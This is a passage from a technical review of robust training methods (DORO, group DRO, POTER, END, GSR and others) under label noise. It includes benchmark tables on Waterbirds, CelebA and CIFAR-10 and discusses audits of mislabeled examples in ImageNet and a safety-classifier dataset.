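Trimming also made training steadier. Zhai and colleagues tested the CelebA models after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy over the 30 epochs. They used α = 0.1 for the CVaR methods, α = 0.3 for the χ² methods and ε = 0.01.

| Method | Standard deviation of average accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy (points) |
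|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| χ² DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| χ²-DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

DORO removed most of the swings in average accuracy, but only about a fifth to a third of the swings in worst-group accuracy. With CVaR-DORO, worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much as with ERM. A user who stops at the wrong epoch can therefore get a much worse model than the one in the main table.

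### Choosing a model without group labels

Zhai and colleagues avoided bad epochs by saving the model after each epoch and using group labels to select the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also chose α and ε by worst-group accuracy. Relying on group labels is a serious limitation, because CVaR and DORO are meant for situations where nobody knows the groups.

They therefore tried three rules that need no group labels: keep the model with the highest average validation accuracy, the lowest validation CVaR, or the lowest validation DORO risk. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, with α = 0.2 for every method except ERM and ε = 0.005 for DORO.

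| Method | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| χ² DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Without group labels, CVaR-DORO's 18-point lead over ERM disappears. Even these figures slightly overstate its performance, because its α and ε still come from the search that used group labels. Just Train Twice, which does not trim any examples, had a similar drop when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy.

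Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR fails because CVaR is only an upper bound on a group's loss, so that model may not have the lowest group loss. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which implies that every selection rule has some groups for which it does no better than picking the model with the highest average accuracy. A useful rule therefore has to assume something about the groups, and Zhai and colleagues leave the problem of finding one open.

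In practice, DORO still needs some group labels. A team that can label a validation set by group may see a benefit on the rest of its data, but on this evidence there is little reason to prefer DORO to ERM without knowing which groups matter. *Contextures* (2025), which presents DORO as part of its own research, also questions whether the many DRO methods of the past decade lead to models that generalize better when the data shift.

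### Later tests on uncorrupted data

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the DORO experiments in 2025 or 2026, but other results on CelebA suggest that its original errors are not severe enough to ruin tail-focused training. Just Train Twice, which does not filter out wrong labels, scored nine points higher than CVaR-DORO in CelebA's worst group, although the two studies used different training setups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* found that, with no added label noise, Just Train Twice did about as well as, or slightly better than, the paper's noise-resistant method on Waterbirds and CelebA.

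*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to a replication, extends the idea behind DORO to models that predict how long patients will live. In the standard Cox model, which ranks patients by risk, one patient's loss depends on the other patients still alive when that patient dies, so a method cannot simply sort the losses and drop the largest. Their algorithm instead adjusts the weights step by step. For ordinary losses, which can be sorted, the objective includes CVaR-DORO as a special case.

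Kim and colleagues tested it on METABRIC, which covers 1,793 breast cancer patients, and FLC, which covers 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county. Each dataset has four groups, based on age and either tumor type or sex. They chose all settings without group labels, using the average loss on the worst 10% of validation cases for the DRO methods. The table shows the C-index in the worst group, averaged over ten runs without added outliers. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people that the model ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

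| Dataset and model | Ordinary Cox training | χ² DRO | Trimmed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| METABRIC, neural network | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| FLC, linear | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| FLC, neural network | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.605 |

The trimmed method has a noticeable lead only for the linear model on METABRIC, and the standard deviations of the scores across runs were 0.026 to 0.051. The search could also set ε to zero, so the method may not have trimmed anything. When Kim and colleagues replaced the survival times of 2% of the METABRIC training patients with misleading ones, the trimmed method's lead over ordinary training for the linear model grew from 0.03 to 0.11. Trimming may help less when a dataset's own errors are few or mild.

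### Benchmarks with corrected labels

Correcting a dataset's labels overcomes the main weakness of these experiments by revealing which labels were wrong. Jo and colleagues corrected the labels in Waterbirds after group DRO unexpectedly scored higher in the worst group on a harder version they had made (91.7%) than on the original (90.6%). In the harder version, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl such as mallards, and the test images showed only seabirds such as gulls.

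The explanation was a labeling mistake in the original dataset, which classed three land birds (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) as waterbirds. The harder version had the right labels. Correcting the original dataset raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 94.1% and removed over a third of its apparent errors in the worst group.

The mistake had also hidden most of the difference between group DRO and Jo and colleagues' own method, which extends group DRO to guard against shifts within each group. Their method led by only 0.2 points on the original labels, but by 1.0 point (95.1% to 94.1%) on the corrected ones. Correcting the labels improved each method by more than either of these gaps.

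It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on corrected labels. Jo and colleagues describe correcting the whole dataset, which suggests that the test labels changed too, and correcting a test label raises the score of a model that had already classified the image correctly. Training one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, then testing both against corrected labels, would separate the two effects. They also give no result for ordinary training (ERM) on the corrected data, so the experiment cannot show whether the wrong labels hurt group DRO more than they hurt ERM.

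Group labels can also be wrong. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) reports that group DRO did better on Waterbirds with groups inferred by an algorithm than with the official ones. Some backgrounds labeled as water are mostly sand or vegetation, and some labeled as land are mostly water, which may explain the result. Some of the groups that Zhai and colleagues defined for CelebA depend on whether annotators considered a person attractive, a matter of opinion with no correct answer to check the labels against. Annotators marked 70% of blond people as attractive but only 48% of everyone else. Such errors affect both the groups that group DRO protects and the worst-group accuracy used to judge every method.

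Trimming by loss might not have removed the mislabeled birds, because a network can learn a labeling mistake that covers a whole species. Someone who knows birds would spot the mistake from the list of species.

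## Experiments with labels flipped on purpose

When experimenters flip labels on purpose, they know which labels are wrong. They flip a known share of the training labels, leave the test labels unchanged and measure worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues flipped some COMPAS labels, but most such experiments use Waterbirds and CelebA, where the rare groups are exceptions to a strong pattern in the data.

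The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the bird appears on its usual background. Only 184 images show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the rare group is blond men.

Random flips are so harmful to these groups because mislabeled images from a large group can far outnumber the correctly labeled images from a small one. At 30% symmetric noise, about 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their correct label, while about 1,049 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". Among land images labeled "waterbird", wrong labels therefore outnumber right ones by 27 to 1, and a model that relies on the background has a high loss on all of these images. Even at 10% noise, the ratio is 7 to 1. In CelebA at 30% noise, about 21 men are wrongly labeled blond for every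 man correctly labeled blond.

### Worst-group accuracy under random flips

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent under symmetric noise. The figures for group DRO, AFR, KNN-RAD and POTER come from Jo and colleagues' 2026 paper on optimal transport, and the rest come from Oh and colleagues. AFR trains an ordinary model, then retrains only its last layer with extra weight on badly fitted examples. END, KNN-RAD and POTER are designed to withstand label noise.

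| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, no flips | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
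| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

At 30% label noise, group DRO loses 38 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA, while ERM loses 6 points on Waterbirds and almost nothing on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO ends up about 11 points below ERM. The group DRO and ERM results come from different studies, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the difference between their drops is too large to blame on training details. If group DRO forms its groups from the recorded labels, 96% of its "waterbirds on land" group are landbirds at this noise rate, so lowering that group's loss means learning to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

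Just Train Twice performs worst. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model had largely learned the flipped labels. A good first-stage model's predictions differ from nearly all the flipped labels, so the method repeats nearly all of those examples. With 20% noise, wrong labels outnumber right ones in the whole training set once the flipped examples are repeated more than four times.

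Upweighting rare groups does not always make training this sensitive to flipped labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) compares ways of retraining only the last layer of a network. One baseline used trusted group labels to weight each group in inverse proportion to its size, regardless of the losses. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.6% to 84.8% at 30% label noise. A method called SELF, which retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest losses, fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at only 10% noise. Both methods started from a network trained on clean labels, so most of the difference comes from how they chose examples.

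### POTER and its trusted reference set

POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, replaces the loss with a measure of how well each training example matches a small trusted dataset. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. It works as follows:

1. Run every image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and keep the resulting features. This network has never seen the noisy labels.
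2. Build a reference set from validation images with trusted class and group labels. For the symmetric noise tests, it contains, within each class, equal numbers of images that follow the usual pattern and images that break it.
3. For each class separately, find the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images. The cost is the squared distance between their features. Images labeled "waterbird" can go only to reference waterbirds. Without this rule, a landbird on water could match a waterbird on water because of the shared background.
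4. Compute each training image's dual potential fᵢ, which is the rate at which the total transport cost would rise if that image had more weight. A low value means that the training data contain too few images of a kind that the reference set calls for.
5. Turn the potentials into weights, rescale them so that each class has the same total, cap the largest, and train once with the weighted data.

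The weights follow the formula

wᵢ = e^(−fᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ e^(−fⱼ/κ)

where a smaller κ makes the weights more unequal. With κ = 0.5, an image whose potential is 1 lower than another's gets 7.4 times as much weight. The formula has the same shape as an exponential tilt, with the transport score in place of the loss.

POTER gives more weight to images that lie close to the reference waterbirds, so a real waterbird on land gets a lot of weight and a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird gets little. With the original Waterbirds labels and only rare-group images as the reference, POTER gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 10.2 and landbirds on land 0.3, compared with 1 under ERM.

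When Jo and colleagues replaced the optimal transport potentials with each image's average distance to its nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on the original labels fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Many common images may lie near the same few reference images. A distance score gives all of these common images a high weight, whereas under optimal transport they share a limited amount of reference weight.

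POTER has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table at every noise level above zero, but its 0.4-point lead over END on CelebA at 30% noise is well within the variation between runs. On CivilComments at 30% noise, POTER scored 63.1%, AFR 63.3% and KNN-RAD 62.9%, while group DRO scored 50.1%. The main imbalance in CivilComments is between toxic and non-toxic comments, and methods that balance the two classes already correct much of it. Tuning AFR on clean validation data led to nearly equal weights within each class.

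The trusted data are a large part of POTER's advantage. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, where only about 39 keep their correct label at 30% noise. With that many trusted examples, one could train on them directly, as a method called DFR does by retraining the last layer on group-balanced validation data. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFR reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds without added noise. The noise comparisons for POTER do not include this version of DFR, so they do not show that reweighting the noisy data is the best use of the trusted set.

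Further tests suggest that POTER could work with a smaller or less well-labeled reference set. On Waterbirds, it reached 89.8% with about 60 reference images and 82.5% with 30% of the reference labels flipped. It reached 89.3% when the whole validation set served as the reference and no group labels were used, even to choose the model. However, none of these tests added noise to the training labels. The last test also benefits from the Waterbirds validation set being built so that each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water.

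### Nearest-neighbor correction and noise in the rare groups

KNN-RAD corrects labels before upweighting any examples. As Stromberg and colleagues describe it, the method uses features from a trained network to find each example's k nearest neighbors and replaces the example's label with the majority label among them. It then trains a deliberately simple classifier on the corrected data, upweights the examples that this classifier gets wrong, and retrains the last layer.

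The vote works well when errors are random and neighbors belong to the same class. At 30% noise, a vote among 5 neighbors is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 is wrong only about 2% of the time. More noise therefore requires more neighbors. A small group may not have that many members, in which case the vote has to include neighbors from other groups.

In Stromberg and colleagues' original experiments, KNN-RAD scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 79.5% on CelebA at 30% noise. Without the correction, the same retraining method scored 19.5% and 0%. When Jo and colleagues reran KNN-RAD, it scored only 68.9% and 70.2%. Stromberg and colleagues had used features from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the validation data they used to retrain the last layer. Jo and colleagues let the noise affect the whole process, which is closer to what a user with a noisy dataset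 would face.

Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the rare groups, which were blond men in CelebA and two groups in Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) by the share of labels flipped in those groups.

| Dataset and method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
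| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

The overall noise rate is a poor measure of this damage. Flipping 60% of the labels in the rare Waterbirds groups changes about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set. That lowers KNN-RAD to 7.5%, whereas flipping 30% of all labels leaves it at 68.9%. In CelebA, flipping 60% of the rare group's labels changes only 0.5% of the training labels.

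Once most labels in a neighborhood are wrong, voting adds more errors. If 60% of a group's labels are wrong and each label is replaced by the majority vote of 25 members of the same group, about 85% end up wrong. KNN-RAD's accuracy had already dropped a long way with 40% of labels wrong, when voting within the group should still help. Votes from common groups with the opposite label may explain this. The drop on CelebA is much smaller, perhaps because none of the blond women's labels were flipped, so correct labels can still outnumber wrong ones in the vote.

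POTER holds up because the correct answers come from a reference set outside the noisy data. With 60% of a group's labels flipped, the training set alone supports the wrong rule for that group, so no method could recover the right one without other information or assumptions. For this test, Jo and colleagues built the reference set only from groups that break the usual pattern (in CelebA, blond men and non-blond women), which differs from how they built it for symmetric noise. Someone who does not know where the errors are would have to try both versions and compare them on the validation set.

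Jo and colleagues report results only for KNN-RAD and POTER in this test, so it shows a weakness of neighbor voting but not how CVaR, group DRO or DORO would perform with the same errors.

### Uncertainty, simple groups and influence

Earlier remedies used signals that depend less on a single recorded label. END, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the model's uncertainty. Flipping a label changes the loss but not the uncertainty of the prediction, as long as the model has not memorized the flipped label.

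END trains an identification model with mean absolute error, a loss that limits the influence of badly fitted examples, and adds a penalty for overconfident predictions. It averages the predictions of several versions of the model saved during training and selects the examples with the least certain averages. END then trains a second model with ERM on the original data plus extra copies of the selected examples. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the selected examples came from the rare groups, which make up 5% of the data.

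With no added noise, however, END's 82.8% on Waterbirds was 8 points below group DRO, and below Just Train Twice as well. END also misses rare examples that the model gets wrong with confidence. The biased toxicity classifier described earlier gave a 3% probability to the correct label of the friendly comment about religion. That prediction is as certain as the one for the mislabeled thank-you note, so END would select neither comment. This avoids emphasizing the wrong label but does not help the model with the friendly comment. END penalizes overconfidence to make confident errors like this one less common.

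*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* keeps the loss but limits the sampler to groups that share simple features, which randomly mislabeled examples do not. The sampler is a small network or a linear function that takes the learner's features and the recorded label and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. Training raises the weight when the loss is above a threshold, lowers it when the loss is below, and penalizes complicated weighting rules.

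Without added noise, one version of the method reached worst-group accuracies of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA, compared with 75.5% and 64.7% for CVaR. When the experimenters flipped labels at random, this version did better than CVaR and Just Train Twice on both datasets.

The restriction works only if the features describe both the object and its surroundings. Even a description as simple as "labeled waterbird, on land" picks out 27 wrong labels for every right one at 30% noise, so the sampler must also be able to use the bird's appearance. According to the paper, if the restricted sampler could still separate out the wrong labels, the learner would end up memorizing them.

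A more recent method, GSR, asks whether each example helps on trusted data. Qiao and colleagues set aside part of the training set, for example 10%, and train a network on the rest. They then freeze everything except the last layer and repeat these steps:

1. Train the last layer on the weighted held-out examples.
2. Measure the loss of each group in a trusted target set, and put more emphasis on groups with high loss.
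3. Estimate how a small increase in each held-out example's weight would change those losses.
4. Raise the weights of examples that lower the losses, and reduce the weights of those that raise them.

The estimate in step 3 is the influence of example i on group g:

−∇L_g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

L_g is the group's average loss on the target set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Restricting θ to the last layer makes H small enough to invert. Without H, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.5% instead of 92.9%.

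When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels, GSR's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. In Waterbirds, GSR gave weights close to zero to nearly all the mislabeled examples from rare groups. However, the test was fairly easy because the network had learned its features from clean labels. With 10% held out, the noisy part of Waterbirds is also small, at about 480 images compared with roughly 600 in the clean target set. The result is good evidence that influence can identify harmful labels, but weaker evidence that GSR could work on a dataset in which 40% of all labels are wrong.

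Li, Beirami and colleagues tested the two-level tilt described earlier under label noise and class imbalance together. They used data on which protein fragments an HIV enzyme cuts, and treated each class as a group. Combining a negative tilt within classes with a positive tilt across them worked better than methods designed for only one of the two problems. Using classes as groups requires no extra annotation, but a flipped label then puts an example in the wrong group.

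### CreDRO and milder upweighting

Upweighting high losses does not always fail on noisy labels. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present CreDRO, which trains several networks with CVaR, each at a different tail fraction α, and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. With five networks, the values of α are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and each network applies its fraction to every training batch.

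They flipped 10% and 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the networks disagreed more on unfamiliar kinds of images. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 test image, as a percentage. The unfamiliar images are house numbers (SVHN) or objects from other classes (CIFAR-100). The networks in the ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting points. The random control upweights randomly chosen examples instead of those with high losses.

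| Method | SVHN, no flips | 10% | 20% | CIFAR-100, no flips | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDRO | 96.6 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 93.8 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 86.2 | 81.7 |
| Random control | – | 88.7 | 83.8 | – | 84.9 | 78.9 |

CreDRO's lead over the ordinary ensemble did not shrink as noise increased. But an earlier ensemble method scored 93.3% against CreDRO's 89.8% when the unfamiliar images were clothing and the noise rate was 20%. At 20% noise, the individual network with α = 0.5 classified 85.4% of test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the one with α = 1 and an average of 84.4% in the ordinary ensemble.

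Wang and colleagues suggest that mislabeled examples rarely dominate the selection because their losses vary erratically from one pass to the next, while rare examples have consistently high losses. However, they do not report which examples the networks selected, and the collapse of Just Train Twice suggests that mislabeled examples can dominate such a selection.

A simpler explanation is that the objective was mild. With α = 0.5, no example gets more than twice its ordinary weight, so if 20% of the labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples can take up at most 40% of the training weight. With α = 0.2, they could take up all of the weight. Wang and colleagues avoided values below 0.5 because they expected training on so few examples to be unstable.

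CIFAR-10 also tolerates wrong labels better because it has ten equally common classes, and random flips spread the wrong labels over nine alternatives. Even if wrong labels make up 40% of the weight, each wrong class gets only about 4%, compared with 60% for the correct one. Waterbirds has only two classes, and one of its groups has just 56 images, so wrong labels in that group can easily outnumber right ones.

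The experiments also measure different things. A model can detect unfamiliar images and classify the average CIFAR-10 image correctly while failing on a rare group, so CreDRO's results are compatible with group DRO's collapse. Testing α = 0.5 on noisy Waterbirds, or a much smaller α on noisy CIFAR-10, would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the task.

### Random flips and systematic errors

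Experiments with random flips can overstate how well a remedy handles real labeling errors. Random flipping is as likely to change the label of an obvious image as an ambiguous one, and an obvious landbird labeled "waterbird" has a very high loss. Annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images, where a wrong label has a moderate loss and is harder to detect.

Real labeling errors also tend to follow patterns; in Waterbirds, for example, three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds. The test set contains the same errors, so some of the labels these experiments treat as clean are wrong.

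Oh and colleagues ran one test using only the noise already in the data. They predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using laboratory measurements that vary with experimental conditions. On the Davis dataset, the squared error in the worst group was 0.86 with ERM, 1.20 when they repeated the examples with the highest losses, and 0.79 with END. The methods ranked in the same order as with flipped labels, but the scores varied considerably between runs, and END's lead over ERM was small by comparison.

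Systematic mistakes would be a harder test for most of these remedies. If one annotator wrongly labeled all the recipe messages from the earlier example "harmful", neighbor voting would confirm the label, because similar recipes all have it. A sampler limited to simple groups could easily select these messages. A model that had learned the pattern would be confident about them, so END would not detect anything unusual.

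POTER and GSR could catch the mistake if their trusted data included recipes with the correct label. If the trusted data contained no recipes, POTER would probably give the recipes a low weight, since they resemble none of the harmful messages in the reference set. It would do the same if the recipes really were a drug dealers' code.

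## Relabeling audits and tests that separate hard examples from wrong labels

A person looking at a high-loss example can often tell whether its label is wrong. Several research teams have had people relabel the examples that models predict incorrectly or with low confidence, which gives a direct estimate of how many are mislabeled. Others have looked for automatic signals to reduce the need for this checking.

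### Images that all classifiers get wrong

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo studied ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which fall into 1,000 classes. People have relabeled all the images twice. In the more recent effort, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every object they noticed. Guo counts an original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to the labeled class, which is true of 11.1% of the images.

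Guo then ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and kept the 1,892 images (3.8% of the total) that all 66 got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could name a different object in the picture and still count as wrong. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present. These are the closest to the examples a tail-focused objective is meant to emphasize, and images with wrong labels outnumber them by more than five to one.

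The selection also misses most of the errors, since the 1,892 images include only about 1,120 (21%) of the roughly 5,400 mislabeled ones. A typical ImageNet classifier predicts the recorded label for 47% of the mislabeled images, perhaps because it learned the same labeling habits from the training set. Dropping the highest-loss images would leave errors like these in the data.

### How stricter selection collects more errors

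The share of errors depends mainly on how few images the selection lets through. Let f be the share of all images that survive, π the share of labels that are wrong overall, and c the share of mislabeled images that survive. The share of survivors with a wrong label is then

θ = πc / f

For the 66 classifiers this is 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or 61%. As the selection gets stricter, both c and f fall, and θ rises because c falls more slowly. Guo found that c is roughly proportional to a power of f. When the selection gets stricter by requiring more classifiers to fail, the fitted curve is

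θ ≈ 1.48 · π · f^(−0.42)

Each halving of f therefore multiplies the share of wrong labels by about 1.34. A single ResNet-50, a standard image network, gets a quarter of the images wrong. Among those images, the curve gives 29% wrong labels, and Guo measured 28%. Among the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, the curve gives 65%, slightly above the measured 61%.

Guo fitted the curve on one family of models and tested it on two others, where the predictions missed by 2.4 percentage points on average. Those tests used the same images, however. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, the curve did well only for mild selection:

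| Images kept from ImageNet-V2 | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, found |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 27% | 27% |
| At least 50 of 66 classifiers get them wrong | 33% | 43% |
| All 66 classifiers get them wrong | 46% | 67% |

The curve was also too low on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of test labels are wrong. The strictest selections left between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabeled. Guo's explanation is that good CIFAR-10 classifiers almost never misclassify a correctly labeled image, which leaves few hard images among the mislabeled ones. If that is right, mislabeled examples should make up a larger share of a model's high-loss examples as the model improves.

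Checking the selected examples by hand can remove most of the wrong labels, but it doesn't always. To make ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a classifier got wrong. About 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed from ImageNet-Hard, 32% of its images from ImageNet still had no correct label. The estimate for its images from other sources is 41%, which makes about 36% overall.

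AI models can do some of this checking. Guo used two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check the labels of images that classifiers had got wrong. When both models flagged a label as wrong, they were right 86% of the time, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

### From test images to training losses

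Guo's 61% does not estimate how much of a CVaR tail consists of label errors, because the 66 classifiers never trained on the validation images. A network can memorize a wrong label in its own training set, and its loss on that example is then low. The audit is therefore most relevant to training that stops early or leaves many examples unfitted. It is also relevant to cross-validation, where each example's loss comes from a model that did not train on it.

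Agreement among 66 classifiers is also a steadier signal than one model's loss. But whether they predict the label is a cruder measure than loss, so Guo also ranked the images by the average probability the classifiers gave the recorded label. Among the lowest-ranked 3.8%, 58% had wrong labels. A CVaR objective that used this ranking with α = 0.038 would put 58% of its weight on mislabeled images.

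Tail-focused training also changes the losses it uses to select examples. If the extra weight helps a model learn the hard but correctly labeled examples first, mislabeled examples will make up a growing share of the tail. An audit of a model trained in the ordinary way could then underestimate that share.

Some images that most classifiers get wrong are hard rather than mislabeled. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 validation images, and for 444 of these, both relabelings agree that the picture shows only the labeled class. Other models that Guo held back for testing classified 44% of the 444 correctly, so these images remain difficult even with trustworthy labels, and a method that discarded all 5,735 would lose them.

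### Relabeling prompts for harm

Harmful content is harder to relabel because people disagree about what is harmful. The clearest audit covers WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers that labels prompts to AI language models as safe or harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and applied them to the rest. They kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. Six university students then relabeled 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels.

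The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise a request (for example, as fiction or role-play), from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. The paper describes these two figures as shares of the prompts originally marked safe, but they are consistent with the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts of each kind. The rate among adversarial prompts originally marked safe must therefore be higher than 18.7%.

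Because of this selection, the figures do not represent WildGuardMix as a whole or a CVaR tail. A prompt with a probability of harm between 35% and 65% has a loss between 0.43 and 1.05, whichever label it has. The audit left out the prompts with the highest losses, which are those where a classifier's confident prediction contradicts the label.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Many of the changed labels may reflect disagreement rather than mistakes. On prompts that more than one student labeled, Ferrao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 for the choice between safe and harmful. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If about half the labels are "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 means that two students gave the same label about 78% of the time. The original labels matched the students' labels 72.5% of the time, only slightly less often than another student's would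 have.

The new labels seem somewhat better for training. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts but replaced the original labels with the students', its F1 score on other datasets rose from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that should be flagged) and recall (the share of items that should be flagged that the model does flag). A gain this small is consistent with a mixture of corrected mistakes and changes of opinion.

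One of the prompts asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and the annotator labeled it completely harmful. Another moderator could reasonably allow it, and more careful labeling would not resolve the disagreement. By contrast, if someone misread a role-playing prompt about aiming in a video game as a request about real weapons and marked it harmful, that would be a mistake with a clear correction.

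In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an automated moderation system to find inconsistent and controversial labels in five public datasets of violent, sexual and other sensitive images. They confirmed the findings by hand and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom have accepted them. Standards differ between regions and communities, as they point out, so a correction that is right under one platform's rules can be wrong under another's.

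Extra labels from independent annotators help separate accidental mistakes from real disagreement, because annotators usually outvote a mistake but stay split on a disputed prompt. Disputed prompts have a minimum achievable loss, like the noisy group under group DRO. If 60% of people call a type of prompt harmful, its average loss cannot fall below 0.67, so tail-focused training would keep giving it extra weight.

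Disputed labels seem to be concentrated among the examples models fail on. In VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images with ten human answers each, Guo counts the official answer as disputed when fewer than half the annotators gave it. By that measure, 19% of all questions have disputed answers, compared with 66% of the questions that six AI models all got wrong. Some moderation systems, such as Qwen3Guard, have a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on the policy (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026, *GLiGuard*). With that label in the training set, an objective could exclude disputed prompts from the tail without treating them as errors.

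### Margins averaged over training

Relabeling everything is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of a wrong label in how a model learns each example. The best-known signal is the area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. For an example x with recorded label y, the margin after training epoch t is

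M_t(x, y) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i

where z_i is the score that the network gives class i before it converts scores to probabilities. The margin is negative if another class has a higher score than the recorded one. AUM is the average over T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ_t M_t(x, y)

Suppose someone has labeled a photograph of a bird "dog". Training on that photograph raises its dog score, but training on other birds raises its bird score. The second effect is stronger for most of training, so the AUM is low. With two classes, the margin in any one epoch can be computed directly from the loss. A probability of 0.1 for the assigned label gives a margin of −2.2, and 0.01 gives −4.6. AUM averages these margins over past epochs, so it adds the example's history to the information in the current loss.

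To set the AUM threshold for flagging mislabeled examples, Pleiss and colleagues move some training examples into an extra class. These labels are wrong by construction, so their AUM values show what to expect from mislabeled data. The method flags any remaining example whose AUM is below the 99th percentile of this group. Training stops before the first drop in the learning rate, when the network would start to memorize difficult examples. A second run moves different examples into the extra class so that those used in the first run can be checked too.

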